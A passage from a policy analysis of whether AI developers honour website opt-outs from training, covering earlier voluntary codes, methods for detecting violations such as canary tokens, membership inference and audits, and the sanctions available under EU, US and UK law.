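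Certification made no measurable difference on average. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect on emissions in data from 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The auditors certified management practices rather than results, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code, so a company with poor results probably had little to fear.

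The code may have worked better for safety than for pollution. A study cited in the 2014 paper found that members had fewer accidents than comparable non-members between 1988 and 2001, though the paper's own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no such advantage. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Members may therefore have followed the part of the code that served their own interests.

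### Which differences mattered

Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Both are requests for much the same companies to give up much the same data, but only Global Privacy Control has regular legal force. Some of its modest success may instead come from its clearer meaning, because the law defines sale and sharing, while the W3C never settled what Do Not Track required.

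Responsible Care suggests that exposure alone is not enough to make companies follow a voluntary code. Anyone could look up a member's emissions, and independent auditors later checked its management, but neither led to a penalty. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders," people who can investigate a company and have no stake in the result.

They contrast Responsible Care with the safety program of the American nuclear industry, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The industry's own institute twice gave its assessment of an operator to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators were also few and competed little with one another, so the regulator's involvement may not fully explain the program's success.

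The evidence from robots.txt has the same problem. Search engines gained from cooperating and lost little by skipping pages that sites had closed to them. Sites could also see violations in their own logs and block the crawler immediately. Any one of these conditions might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary, and four cases are too few to tell which.

### Where AI developers fit

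Developers' training crawlers face the same robots.txt files as search engines' crawlers, and publishers can detect and block them in the same way if the crawlers identify themselves truthfully. But training doesn't send publishers visitors, which search engines provide in exchange for crawling. Developers may also badly want the pages that a publisher blocks. AI search products still send publishers some readers, which preserves a weaker form of the exchange.

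Once a developer has copied a page, it is more like an advertising company receiving a Do Not Track signal. Honoring the opt-out means giving up data without getting anything in return, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer complied. Because platforms set many AI opt-outs by default, developers could also use the Digital Advertising Alliance's excuse. But large publishers are in a stronger position than web users were, since they can sell licenses and afford lawsuits.

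AI opt-outs can also get lost between companies, as Global Privacy Control signals do. For instance, a developer that buys pages from a reseller may not receive the publisher's opt-out. A law that made opt-outs binding would do little in such cases unless it also required companies to pass them on.

Like the members of Responsible Care, the companies that promised in 2026 to support the shared training token are large and well known, and could improve their image by making the promise whether or not they train on less refused content. Outsiders would find it harder to check on them than King and Lenox did with chemical companies, because official data list each factory's emissions but no public record lists what each model was trained on. The leading developers are few enough to watch one another, as nuclear operators were, but they compete much harder.

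## How can violations be detected?

A website owner can notice within a day that a crawler has fetched a forbidden page, but outsiders can rarely prove that a developer trained on a particular page. Text may pass through a search index, an archive or a data vendor before it reaches a model, and each stage leaves different evidence.

The developers' game gives a rough idea of how good the evidence has to be. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent retaliation sustains honoring only if the detection probability q is at least 17 percent per period. This minimum rises to 19 percent if an honest developer has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, and to 29 percent if that chance is 5 percent.

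### Server logs and forged names

A server log records the time of each request, the page, the visitor's IP address and the name the visitor gave. The site's owner can compare these entries with its robots.txt, and Cloudflare now does this for its customers. Its *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a tab that lists every crawler that requested a disallowed page, with the crawler's operator, the rule it broke and the number of violations.

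However, any program can call itself GPTBot. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* reports that between 28 July and 23 August 2026, the security company GreyNoise observed requests under six AI crawler names, belonging to four companies, coming from the same 824 addresses. The scanners sending them were looking for files with login details and never requested robots.txt. A site owner who relied on the names alone would have concluded that four AI companies were ignoring robots.txt.

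HUMAN Security estimates that 5.7 percent of all traffic under AI crawler names is forged. DataDome found the highest rate for PerplexityBot, at nearly 2.4 percent in February 2026. Both companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit if the problem looks large.

Site owners can check a bot's claimed name against the IP address ranges its operator publishes. Kim and colleagues used a rougher method in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. If at least 90 percent of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as probable forgeries. Only 33 of 9,103 requests that claimed to come from Googlebot looked suspicious, though filters at the researchers' institution may have already removed others.

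These checks can also fail for genuine crawlers. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied the logs of Glasp, a site they run. Cloudflare had not verified 0.4 percent of the requests made under GPTBot's name and 2.1 percent of those made under ClaudeBot's. But many unverified Googlebot requests closely matched verified ones, so a failed check doesn't prove forgery.

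### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for crawlers to prove their identity. IP address lists aren't enough because many crawlers run on rented cloud servers, and the cloud company's list doesn't show which customer was using an address (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for an IETF working group).

Under the draft, a crawler's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and publishes the public key at a web address. The crawler signs each request with the private key and states where to find the public one. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor that copies the crawler's name still can't produce a valid signature.

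The signature shows only that whoever controls that web address vouches for the request, not that the operator is honest. An operator with a bad record can start again at a new address. The draft also gives websites no way to warn each other about a crawler. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which proposes a registry of signed crawlers, is also still a draft.

The evidence a site owner can collect of a violation depends on which part of the request the crawler signs. Meunier and Major let it sign either the page's full address or only the site's name. With the full address signed, the owner can later prove to a third party that the crawler asked for a refused page, whereas the site's name alone proves a visit but not which page it requested.

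*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes verifiable identity as the next problem for AI agents on the web, which can currently declare who they are but not prove it. Signing requests could provide that proof, but it is voluntary, and it makes a developer's requests easier to refuse, while a scraper that poses as a Chrome user may get in. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth don't work on agents that never identify themselves. Developers will have a reason to sign only if websites treat unsigned automated requests worse than signed ones.

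### Tracing text to a chatbot

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced text from websites into chatbots' answers. A canary token is a piece of text that someone plants in one place so that they can recognize it elsewhere. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a hometown or a favorite food. The server filled the blanks differently for each visitor, which it identified by the visitor's stated name and network. For example, Googlebot might read that Alice came from New York, and another crawler that she came from Los Angeles.

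After two months, in March and April 2026, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. They counted a match only if a chatbot repeated at least two tokens from the same visitor's version. They estimated the chance of two tokens matching by accident at about one in a million.

Eighteen chatbots returned text that the researchers could trace. ChatGPT repeated details served to OpenAI's declared search crawler, as expected. But the researchers counted ten chatbots that repeated details served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or the smaller search engine Brave. Claude's use of Brave was publicly known. Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen repeated details served to Googlebot, though neither company had disclosed using Google's search results. The Googlebot visits came from Google's own network, so these chatbots probably got the text from Google's search results, not from crawlers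 that posed as Googlebot.

Six AI systems, including Grok and Kimi, repeated details that had been served to visitors resembling ordinary browsers. The details Kimi repeated had been served to visitors that used many different browser names, perhaps to avoid detection.

A publisher whose log shows no visits from Perplexity can't conclude that Perplexity lacks its text, because Perplexity could have obtained it through Google Search. To prevent this, the publisher might have to leave Google Search.

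The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and closed the other ten to all crawlers in robots.txt. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still repeated details from both groups of sites, and only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both. This doesn't show that the chatbots' developers broke a rule, because search engines had copied the pages before the refusals appeared. A test of whether developers honor refusals would need sites that refuse crawlers from their first day.

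The experiment covers answers drawn from live or stored web pages, not training. Seiden and colleagues suggest that a longer version of the experiment could also trace text into training. They warn that a scraper could try to spot the tokens by fetching a page under several names and comparing the versions.

### Why one document rarely gives proof

Membership inference tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular text. Most methods rely on models being slightly better at predicting text they were trained on. But a model can also predict a clichéd article well without having trained on it, so accurate prediction doesn't prove that the article was in the training data.

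*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. It measured how often each method rated a text from the training data higher than a similar text from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The best method averaged 0.68. On ordinary web text, the more effective methods averaged only 0.62. They did far better on collections of math problems, which matter less to most publishers.

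In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested the idea under nearly ideal conditions. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model and replaced a tiny part of the data with their own documents. For each of 7,814 matched pairs of documents, they flipped a coin to decide which one the model would train on. The original model had seen the same data in the same order apart from those replacements, so it was an almost perfect comparison.

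No publisher has such a good comparison model, and even with it, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of documents that the tested model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If a developer had trained on 100 of 1,000 refused documents, the test would flag about four of those 100 and nine of the other 900, so most accusations would be false. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31.4 percent. At that rate, most accusations would be correct, but the test would still miss about two thirds of the violations.

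Training on a document can also help a model predict similar documents. Training on scientific papers improved the model's predictions of similar papers it had never seen, and this improvement was larger than the further gain from training on a given paper itself. A model could likewise predict a newspaper's articles well because its developer trained it on other newspapers.

Repetition makes detection easier. Banaei and colleagues detected most papers at the same false-positive rate once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Widely copied articles are therefore easier to detect, but the developer may have found them on sites that never refused use of their content.

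### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines the weak evidence from many documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-positive rate. The same test needed 87 pairs when the comparison was an earlier published version of the model.

Dataset inference requires comparable documents that the developer can't have used, and these are hard to find. A newspaper, for example, has usually published nearly everything it could use for comparison. Even small differences between the comparison documents and the suspected training documents can mislead the test. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) randomly divided one author's blog posts into two groups and trained a model on one of them. Dataset inference still wrongly identified posts that weren't used in training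 as training data.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared three methods of detecting whether a model was trained on particular data. It tested them on 25 models, mostly using collections of test questions, and they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. One method worked well when it had comparison text of the same kind as the text being checked. Without such text, differences between the collections registered as evidence of training.

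Many methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which developers of closed models may not reveal. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. In harder tests, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models that had not used the data in one case and 3 of 20 in another.

A false-positive rate of 5 percent is also too high if many publishers run tests. If 1,000 publishers tested a developer that had used none of their work, about 50 would accuse it.

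Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Measuring how often a test wrongly accuses a developer would require running it on the same model trained without the disputed text. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable proof requires planted random text, watermarks or getting the model to reproduce the disputed text.

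### Text planted in advance

Suppose a publisher picks one string at random from a million, puts it on a page and keeps the others secret. A model that never trained on the page has only a one-in-a-million chance of predicting that string better than all the others. The publisher knows this probability without retraining a model, because it made the random choice itself.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to random strings that a page already contains, such as shortened links. It compares each string with 127 new ones in the same format. The method suits software sites better than newspapers, since few news articles contain such strings.

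A watermark can spread evidence of a violation across ordinary sentences. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, secretly chose 250 pairs of common words and had a language model edit 1,000 exam questions so that the paired words appeared together more often. After training models on the edited questions, they collected 20,000 questions from each model and checked whether it used those pairs together unusually often. They detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs. They also proved that, at the setting they used, the test wrongly flags a model that wasn't trained on the edited questions at most 5 percent of the time. The test needs only the model's output.

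Those models had at most 9 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues added the edited text in a short final round of training. A watermark on one website would probably be much harder to detect in a large model trained on trillions of words. Newspapers are unlikely to let software reword their articles, so watermarks may work best on pages written to carry them.

Publishers who plant text in their pages still can't test for copying until the developer releases a new model, which may be a year or more after it copied the page.

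### Records inside the company

Logs record fetching, but publishers care about whether developers keep their promises about training, and a developer can train on archived or purchased copies without visiting the site. A data vendor can also obscure where its text came from by mixing pages from many sites and discarding the web addresses. Only the developer's own records could show whether a particular training set includes pages from a site that refused such use.

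The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum contents. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary covers the crawlers a developer used, when it collected the data and which large public datasets it included. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must also list the top 10 percent of domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of content.

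The list of scraped domains gives a large publisher a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't settle whether the developer honored the publisher's opt-out, because it doesn't show which pages the developer used or whether the site had opted out at the time. Small sites won't appear on the list. Developers report archives in a separate part of the form, so a site whose pages came through Common Crawl may also be missing.

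*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

More useful records would list each document's source and collection date, the site's preference at that time, and the training sets that included the document. An outside auditor could then check a random sample of documents against archived robots.txt files. If 0.1 percent of the documents violated an opt-out, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation 95 percent of the time. A developer that ignored opt-outs altogether would be much easier to catch. Opted-out pages made up about 8 percent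 of the text in Fan and colleagues' collection, so a sample of 50 documents would almost certainly contain one.

These figures hold only if the auditor sees the real training data. A developer could hide a dataset or falsely claim that a vendor had permission to sell it. If the developer published a cryptographic fingerprint of its records before training began, any later edits would be detectable without revealing the data. But the fingerprint wouldn't expose a dataset left out from the start.

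Employees may know about such a dataset. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but someone who reports only that a developer broke a voluntary promise may not qualify. Developers could close this gap by promising not to punish employees who report ignored opt-outs to the auditor. Even with protection, whistleblowing would be too rare and unpredictable to rely on alone.

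### What each tool contributes

These estimates are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of the tools on leading developers' models.

| Tool | Detection probability (q) | False accusations | Delay | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | High for fetches under a real name, near zero for indirect supply | Common if owners trust names alone | Hours or days | Publishers |
| Signed requests | Little change, and only for crawlers that sign | Far fewer | None added | Developers and websites, a little each |
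| Canary tokens | Moderate for chatbot answers, including indirect supply | Very rare | Weeks or months | Researchers or a common fund |
| Tests on existing text | Low for one document, moderate for a good collection | Common without suitable comparison text | Until a new model appears | Publishers |
| Planted text | Unknown for the largest models | Rare, at a rate the tester chooses | Until a new model appears | Publishers or a common fund |
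| EU summaries | Low, but they show where to look | Possible, since a listed site may not have refused | Months or years | Developers |
| Audited data records | High if the records are complete | Rare | Up to the next audit | Developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Low in any one year, but reaches hidden data | Some, unless documents support the claim | Unpredictable | Mostly the employee, in career risk |

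Requiring signatures could therefore encourage developers to honor the signals even if it exposed no additional violations, because fewer forged names would lead to fewer false alarms. Tests on existing text could discourage them if publishers accused a developer after every positive result.

### A combined design

A monitoring scheme could combine verified crawler identity, random test pages, audited data records and a shared register of incidents. Parts of the first three exist, but using a register to connect them is still only a proposal.

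Site owners can already verify many crawlers by checking published IP address ranges, and some bot-detection companies have begun to support Web Bot Auth. Under the combined design, developers would sign the full URL of every page they request. A site owner who reported a violation would submit the signed request and an archived copy of robots.txt from the day of the request. A report based only on a crawler's name would not count as evidence against its supposed operator.

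Researchers have also tried the methods needed for test pages, but a permanent program would be new. An independent body could place invented pages on ordinary volunteer sites, with a refusal in place from the first day. It would show each crawler a different version and leave some pages open to Common Crawl to trace indirect supply too. From 2027, pages carrying the shared training token would directly test companies' promises about it.

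Random placement makes it hard for a developer to avoid the test. If a developer used text from only 5 percent of the sites that refused, there would be a 92 percent chance that it had used at least one of 50 test sites. That is the chance that planted text gets into the training data, and finding it in the finished model would be harder. The monitors should also combine all 50 sites in one test. Testing each separately at a 1 percent false-positive rate would give an honest developer a 39 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

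EU summaries exist, but audits that compare complete training records with opt-outs are only a proposal. Auditors wouldn't need to visit every developer every year. If they chose one in four at random each year and caught 95 percent of the violators they audited, q would be about 24 percent. That exceeds the 19 percent needed when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, even without counting violations found through logs and test pages. But this calculation assumes complete records, so vendors would also have to pass on the source and stated preference of every document they sell. Otherwise auditors could trace purchased data only as far as the invoice.

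The register would collect reports from publishers, auditors and employees, along with results from test pages. Its staff would give the accused developer a fixed time to answer, distinguish a crawler bug from a disguised visit, and publish each finding to everyone at once. All developers would then see the same evidence, which they need to agree on when someone has defected. The register could also name any dataset containing refused pages, so that every developer who bought it could check its own copy.

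Developers could pay for the register, the test pages and the audits through a fee based on revenue. The register would assign auditors and pay them from the pooled fees, so an auditor's next contract would not depend on the company it was checking.

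## Which sanctions are large and credible enough?

Evidence that a developer ignored opt-outs deters violations only if it leads to a serious penalty. Rivals can respond by ignoring opt-outs too, but that harms publishers and may not deter violations, so outsiders may also have to impose penalties. Most penalties available today are either small and quick or large and slow.

### How large a penalty has to be

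Suppose a court, a regulator or some other outsider charges a developer a penalty F once, when its defection comes to light. The developer still gains T − R from one period of defection, but with probability q it now pays F on top of what it loses when its rivals stop honoring opt-outs. Honoring pays if

T − R ≤ q[F + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)]

With the usual payoffs (T = 16, R = 10, P = 6), the gain from defecting is 6. If δ is 0.8, the losses from rivals' retaliation total 16, and the condition becomes F ≥ 6/q − 16. If rivals don't retaliate, the developer loses only F, so F must be at least 6/q.

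| Detection probability (q) | Smallest F if rivals retaliate | Smallest F if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 104 | 120 |
| 10% | 44 | 60 |
| 24% | 9 | 25 |
| 37.5% | 0 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 12 |

If a period is a year, a penalty of 44 is more than four years of the developer's earnings when everyone honors opt-outs. When q is 50 percent, retaliation alone is enough. The right-hand column fits the version of the game where P is 13, because rivals who prefer mutual defection won't deter anyone by defecting too.

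It makes sense to spend on detection first and combine it with a moderate fine. Economists sometimes argue for enormous fines and few caught offenders, because audits cost money and announcing a higher fine does not. But in this game, detection triggers retaliation as well as the fine. Raising q from 10 to 20 percent cuts the necessary fine from 44 to 14 units. The first improvements help most, with an increase from 5 to 10 percent lowering the fine by 60 units and an increase from 24 to 37.5 percent lowering it by only 9. Randomly auditing one developer in four would give a q of about 24 percent, and the necessary fine would then be less than one year's earnings.

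Very large fines are also less credible. A scraping company with assets worth 5 can't lose more than 5, whatever the fine. Judges tend to want better proof before they impose a ruinous penalty, which lowers the chance of a conviction. If doubling the fine from 44 to 88 halved q from 10 to 5 percent, the expected loss from defecting would fall from 6 to 5.2, so the larger fine would deter less. A regulator may also hesitate to ruin a company whose product millions of people use. If developers see only a one in four chance that the regulator would impose the fine, it has to rise from 44 to 176 to deter them as much.

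Delay also raises the required penalty. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.8, a penalty that arrives five years later counts for only about a third as much, so the required penalty rises from 44 to about 134.

### What EU copyright law adds

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), that permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable statement for content on the web. Copying after a valid opt-out is infringement unless another exception applies.

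German courts have spent years on a case that depends partly on what makes an opt-out valid. In 2021 LAION, a nonprofit that built a public dataset of 5.85 billion image links and captions, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke to check whether it matched its caption. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the picture came from a stock agency whose site prohibited automated access. A Hamburg court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* describes the decision as the first on copies made while assembling an AI training set. The court relied on a separate exception for scientific research and doubted that the general one applied.

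The appeal court disagreed about the general exception. It held that Article 4 covered LAION's copying, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, so the agency's ban did not work as an opt-out. Machine readability was one of the disputed issues, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. At a hearing in September 2026, the presiding judge of Germany's Federal Court of Justice said the download was a copy but left open whether an exception justified it. Before ruling, the judges may have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of their decision, more than five years after the download.

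The EU court is already considering a generative AI case, in which Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, proposed in a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 that training is generally lawful under the mining exception. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar also accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out, and thinks a site's written terms could also be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret them.

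That last point could matter a great deal because Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restrict far more training text than robots.txt does. A language model can now read a page of legal terms, so a developer could find it hard to argue that its crawler can't. But the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) says that some of its views on questions that don't decide the case, including training, are provisional.

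Szpunar advised the court not to answer the training questions, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. A publisher can thus lose because it can't prove what went into a model, before a judge considers the opt-out. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a push in the European Parliament for a presumption that developers would have to rebut by disclosing what they used. Such a rule would raise q in the formula without any new detection tool.

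Advocate General Szpunar was more willing to find infringement when a chatbot composes its answers from freshly fetched articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), lists two factors: whether the chatbot got around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer reuses an article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. A publisher that puts up such a barrier therefore makes its articles harder to fetch and also gains a legal argument. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can.

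Some copyright penalties, however large, would give developers no reason to honor opt-outs. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorized, ruling that memorized lyrics are copies that the mining exception doesn't cover (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A developer would face the same liability for memorizing lyrics from a site that had never opted out. The F in the formula is only the extra penalty for ignoring a signal, so it doesn't include penalties that apply equally to developers who honor signals.

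### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. A regulator can enforce this duty without waiting for a publisher to sue. The duty applies to models sold in the EU even if the developer trained them elsewhere.

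The copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show compliance, turns this into specific commitments. Signatories promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, not get around paywalls, exclude known piracy sites, and name a contact for rightholders' complaints. When the code came out in 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still meet the Act's requirements.

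The code's commitment on opt-outs covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. It doesn't clearly cover training on an archive that someone else crawled for other purposes.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office can also order a developer to withdraw a model, and anyone may file a complaint, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

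For a company with OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be roughly $111 million, or a little more than two years of payments under OpenAI's license with News Corp. Suppose ignoring one such publisher's opt-out saved a developer $50 million and rivals didn't retaliate. The fine would be large enough to deter the developer if q were 50 percent, which requires an F of $100 million, but not if q were 10 percent, which requires $500 million. Revenue has grown since 2024, which raises the maximum fine, but the value of a better model also grows with revenue.

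The likelihood of being sanctioned is the weaker part of the deterrent. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under one of the Act's recitals, the AI Office doesn't have to check training data work by work, so a single publisher's complaint may not lead to action unless it reveals a wider failure.

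The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them a week later and says they went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright. A request for information is only an early step toward a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the office five years to impose one. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The longer limit would make it harder for developers to escape a fine by stalling, but a fine after ten years would deter very little at a δ of 0.8.

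### American courts

The United States has no statute that gives an opt-out legal force, so publishers there have to rely on older law. Most have sued for copyright infringement, and developers answer that training is fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies as of late March 2026.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on books is fair use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but added that training without permission would often be unlawful. If the first view prevails, a developer that ignores an opt-out on a public page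 faces little copyright risk. If the second prevails, the developer may be liable whether or not the site opted out, so neither outcome rewards developers specifically for honoring signals.

Anthropic settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The sum equals 30 years of the News Corp license, so American courts can produce a penalty large enough to matter. But Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books, not for ignoring an opt-out. To avoid a similar penalty, a developer would buy books or crawl more public pages, including pages whose owners had refused. Few websites could bring a similar claim, because the fixed damages that made the case so expensive are available only for works registered with the Copyright Office in time.

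Ziff Davis, which owns several technology and games sites, made a more direct claim against OpenAI. It argued that ignoring robots.txt violated the American law against getting around a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The court rejected the argument at an early stage because robots.txt is more like a sign than a barrier, as Technology Law's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* explains. The law sets damages of at least $200 per violation, so ignoring robots.txt on a million pages could have cost OpenAI $200 million if the court had counted each page as a violation.

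Reddit has tried to avoid this problem in a suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results. It says SerpApi and others bypassed a search engine's technical protections to reach Reddit's posts, and cites robots.txt mainly to show that they knew Reddit objected.

Contract law offers another possible sanction. Reddit sued Anthropic for breaking terms of service that prohibit scraping, but courts are skeptical of terms that a visitor never clicked to accept. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Putting GenAI on Notice* that this objection fails when a crawler copies a whole site, because it also copies the page with the terms, so the company that sent it has actual notice of them and accepts them by continuing to scrape.

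A judge might not accept this argument, because a company can store a billion pages without anyone reading the terms on any of them. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed contract claims by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because the claims conflicted with copyright law. A contract also binds only those who accepted it, so it does little against a developer that gets the pages from an archive.

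Jurcys and Fenwick describe a bipartisan Senate bill that would make developers liable unless they obtained consent first, and White House recommendations from March 2026 that leave fair use to the courts and suggest voluntary licensing. While these positions remain so far apart, a developer can reasonably discount any U.S. penalty for ignoring an opt-out.

### The British order to Google

The UK's competition authority got one company to change its behavior quickly. In October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which lets the authority set rules for the company and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking them. Less than a year later, Google had opened the AI Overviews setting that the authority ordered.

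The threat works because the penalty is large, the authority has only one company to watch, and site owners can see whether their pages still appear in AI Overviews. The same power would work less well for training, which outsiders can't observe. It also applies only to developers with a dominant position in some market, which excludes most of Google's rivals in AI.

In the UK, a company that copies works for commercial training needs permission whether or not a site has opted out, because the copyright exception for text mining covers only noncommercial research. The government had favored an EU-style exception with an opt-out, but backed away from it in March 2026 after an outcry from artists. Developers can largely avoid the permission requirement by training abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image model, trained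 outside the country, was itself an infringing copy.

### Blocking and paid access

Publishers can act much faster than courts by refusing a crawler's requests, though many hesitate because they fear losing readers. A network company that serves pages for millions of sites can make part of that decision for them. More than 20 percent of the web is behind Cloudflare, one such company, according to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026).

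For sites that join on or after 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and AI agents on pages with ads. If a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare applies the rule for the most restricted one, which gives operators a reason to run separate crawlers for search and training. Cloudflare can now also remove a bot from its list of verified bots for abusing content-use signals.

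Losing verified status with Cloudflare could hurt a developer more than any single publisher's block, because it can affect access to many sites at once. It also doesn't require one publisher to give up readers for the benefit of the others. But like any block, it only cuts off future pages, and a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser may lose nothing. Cloudflare also offers to charge the developers it blocks for access, so they have reason to question whether it is a fair judge.

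Paid access reduces the gain from defecting instead of raising the penalty. Cloudflare has been testing Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. A site can admit, block or charge each AI crawler, and a crawler that hasn't paid gets a "payment required" error. If a developer could buy the refused content for 2 units, defecting would gain it only 2 instead of 6. With the other numbers unchanged, the fine needed at a q of 10 percent would drop from 44 to 4.

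The right price is still unclear. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced an experiment called Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of a page's value. One of its two partners is You.com, whose crawler was among the worst violators in TollBit's count, so offering a way to pay may attract companies that ignored a plain refusal.

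Chowdhury proposes a file called terms.txt that would let any site do something similar without Cloudflare. The site lists its terms for each purpose, such as a price or a refusal, and its server checks signed requests against them. The site also decides which pages to leave open to unsigned requests. In the paper's example, a signed request for training costs $0.002, so a million pages would cost $2,000. Chowdhury acknowledges that the server can check who signed a request and whether they have paid, but only a contract can govern what happens to the text afterwards.

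Both sides sign a license, which makes it much easier to enforce than website terms. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licenses at about 280 in April 2026. A large publisher could add a clause that lets it end the license if an independent body finds that the developer has ignored other sites' opt-outs. This would give small publishers some protection through a sanction they could never impose themselves.

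### A ladder of sanctions

These rough judgments compare the sanctions for a large developer that trains on refused pages:

| Sanction | Size | Likelihood | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright suit | Moderate, unless many publishers sue | Low without proof of training | Five years or more |
| AI Act fine | Up to 3% of turnover | Low for isolated violations | Years |
| US copyright suit | Possibly billions | Uncertain until courts settle fair use | Years |
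| US contract claim | Unclear | Low if nobody signed the terms | Years |
| UK conduct requirement | Up to 10% of turnover | High for visible violations by Google, none for most others | Months |
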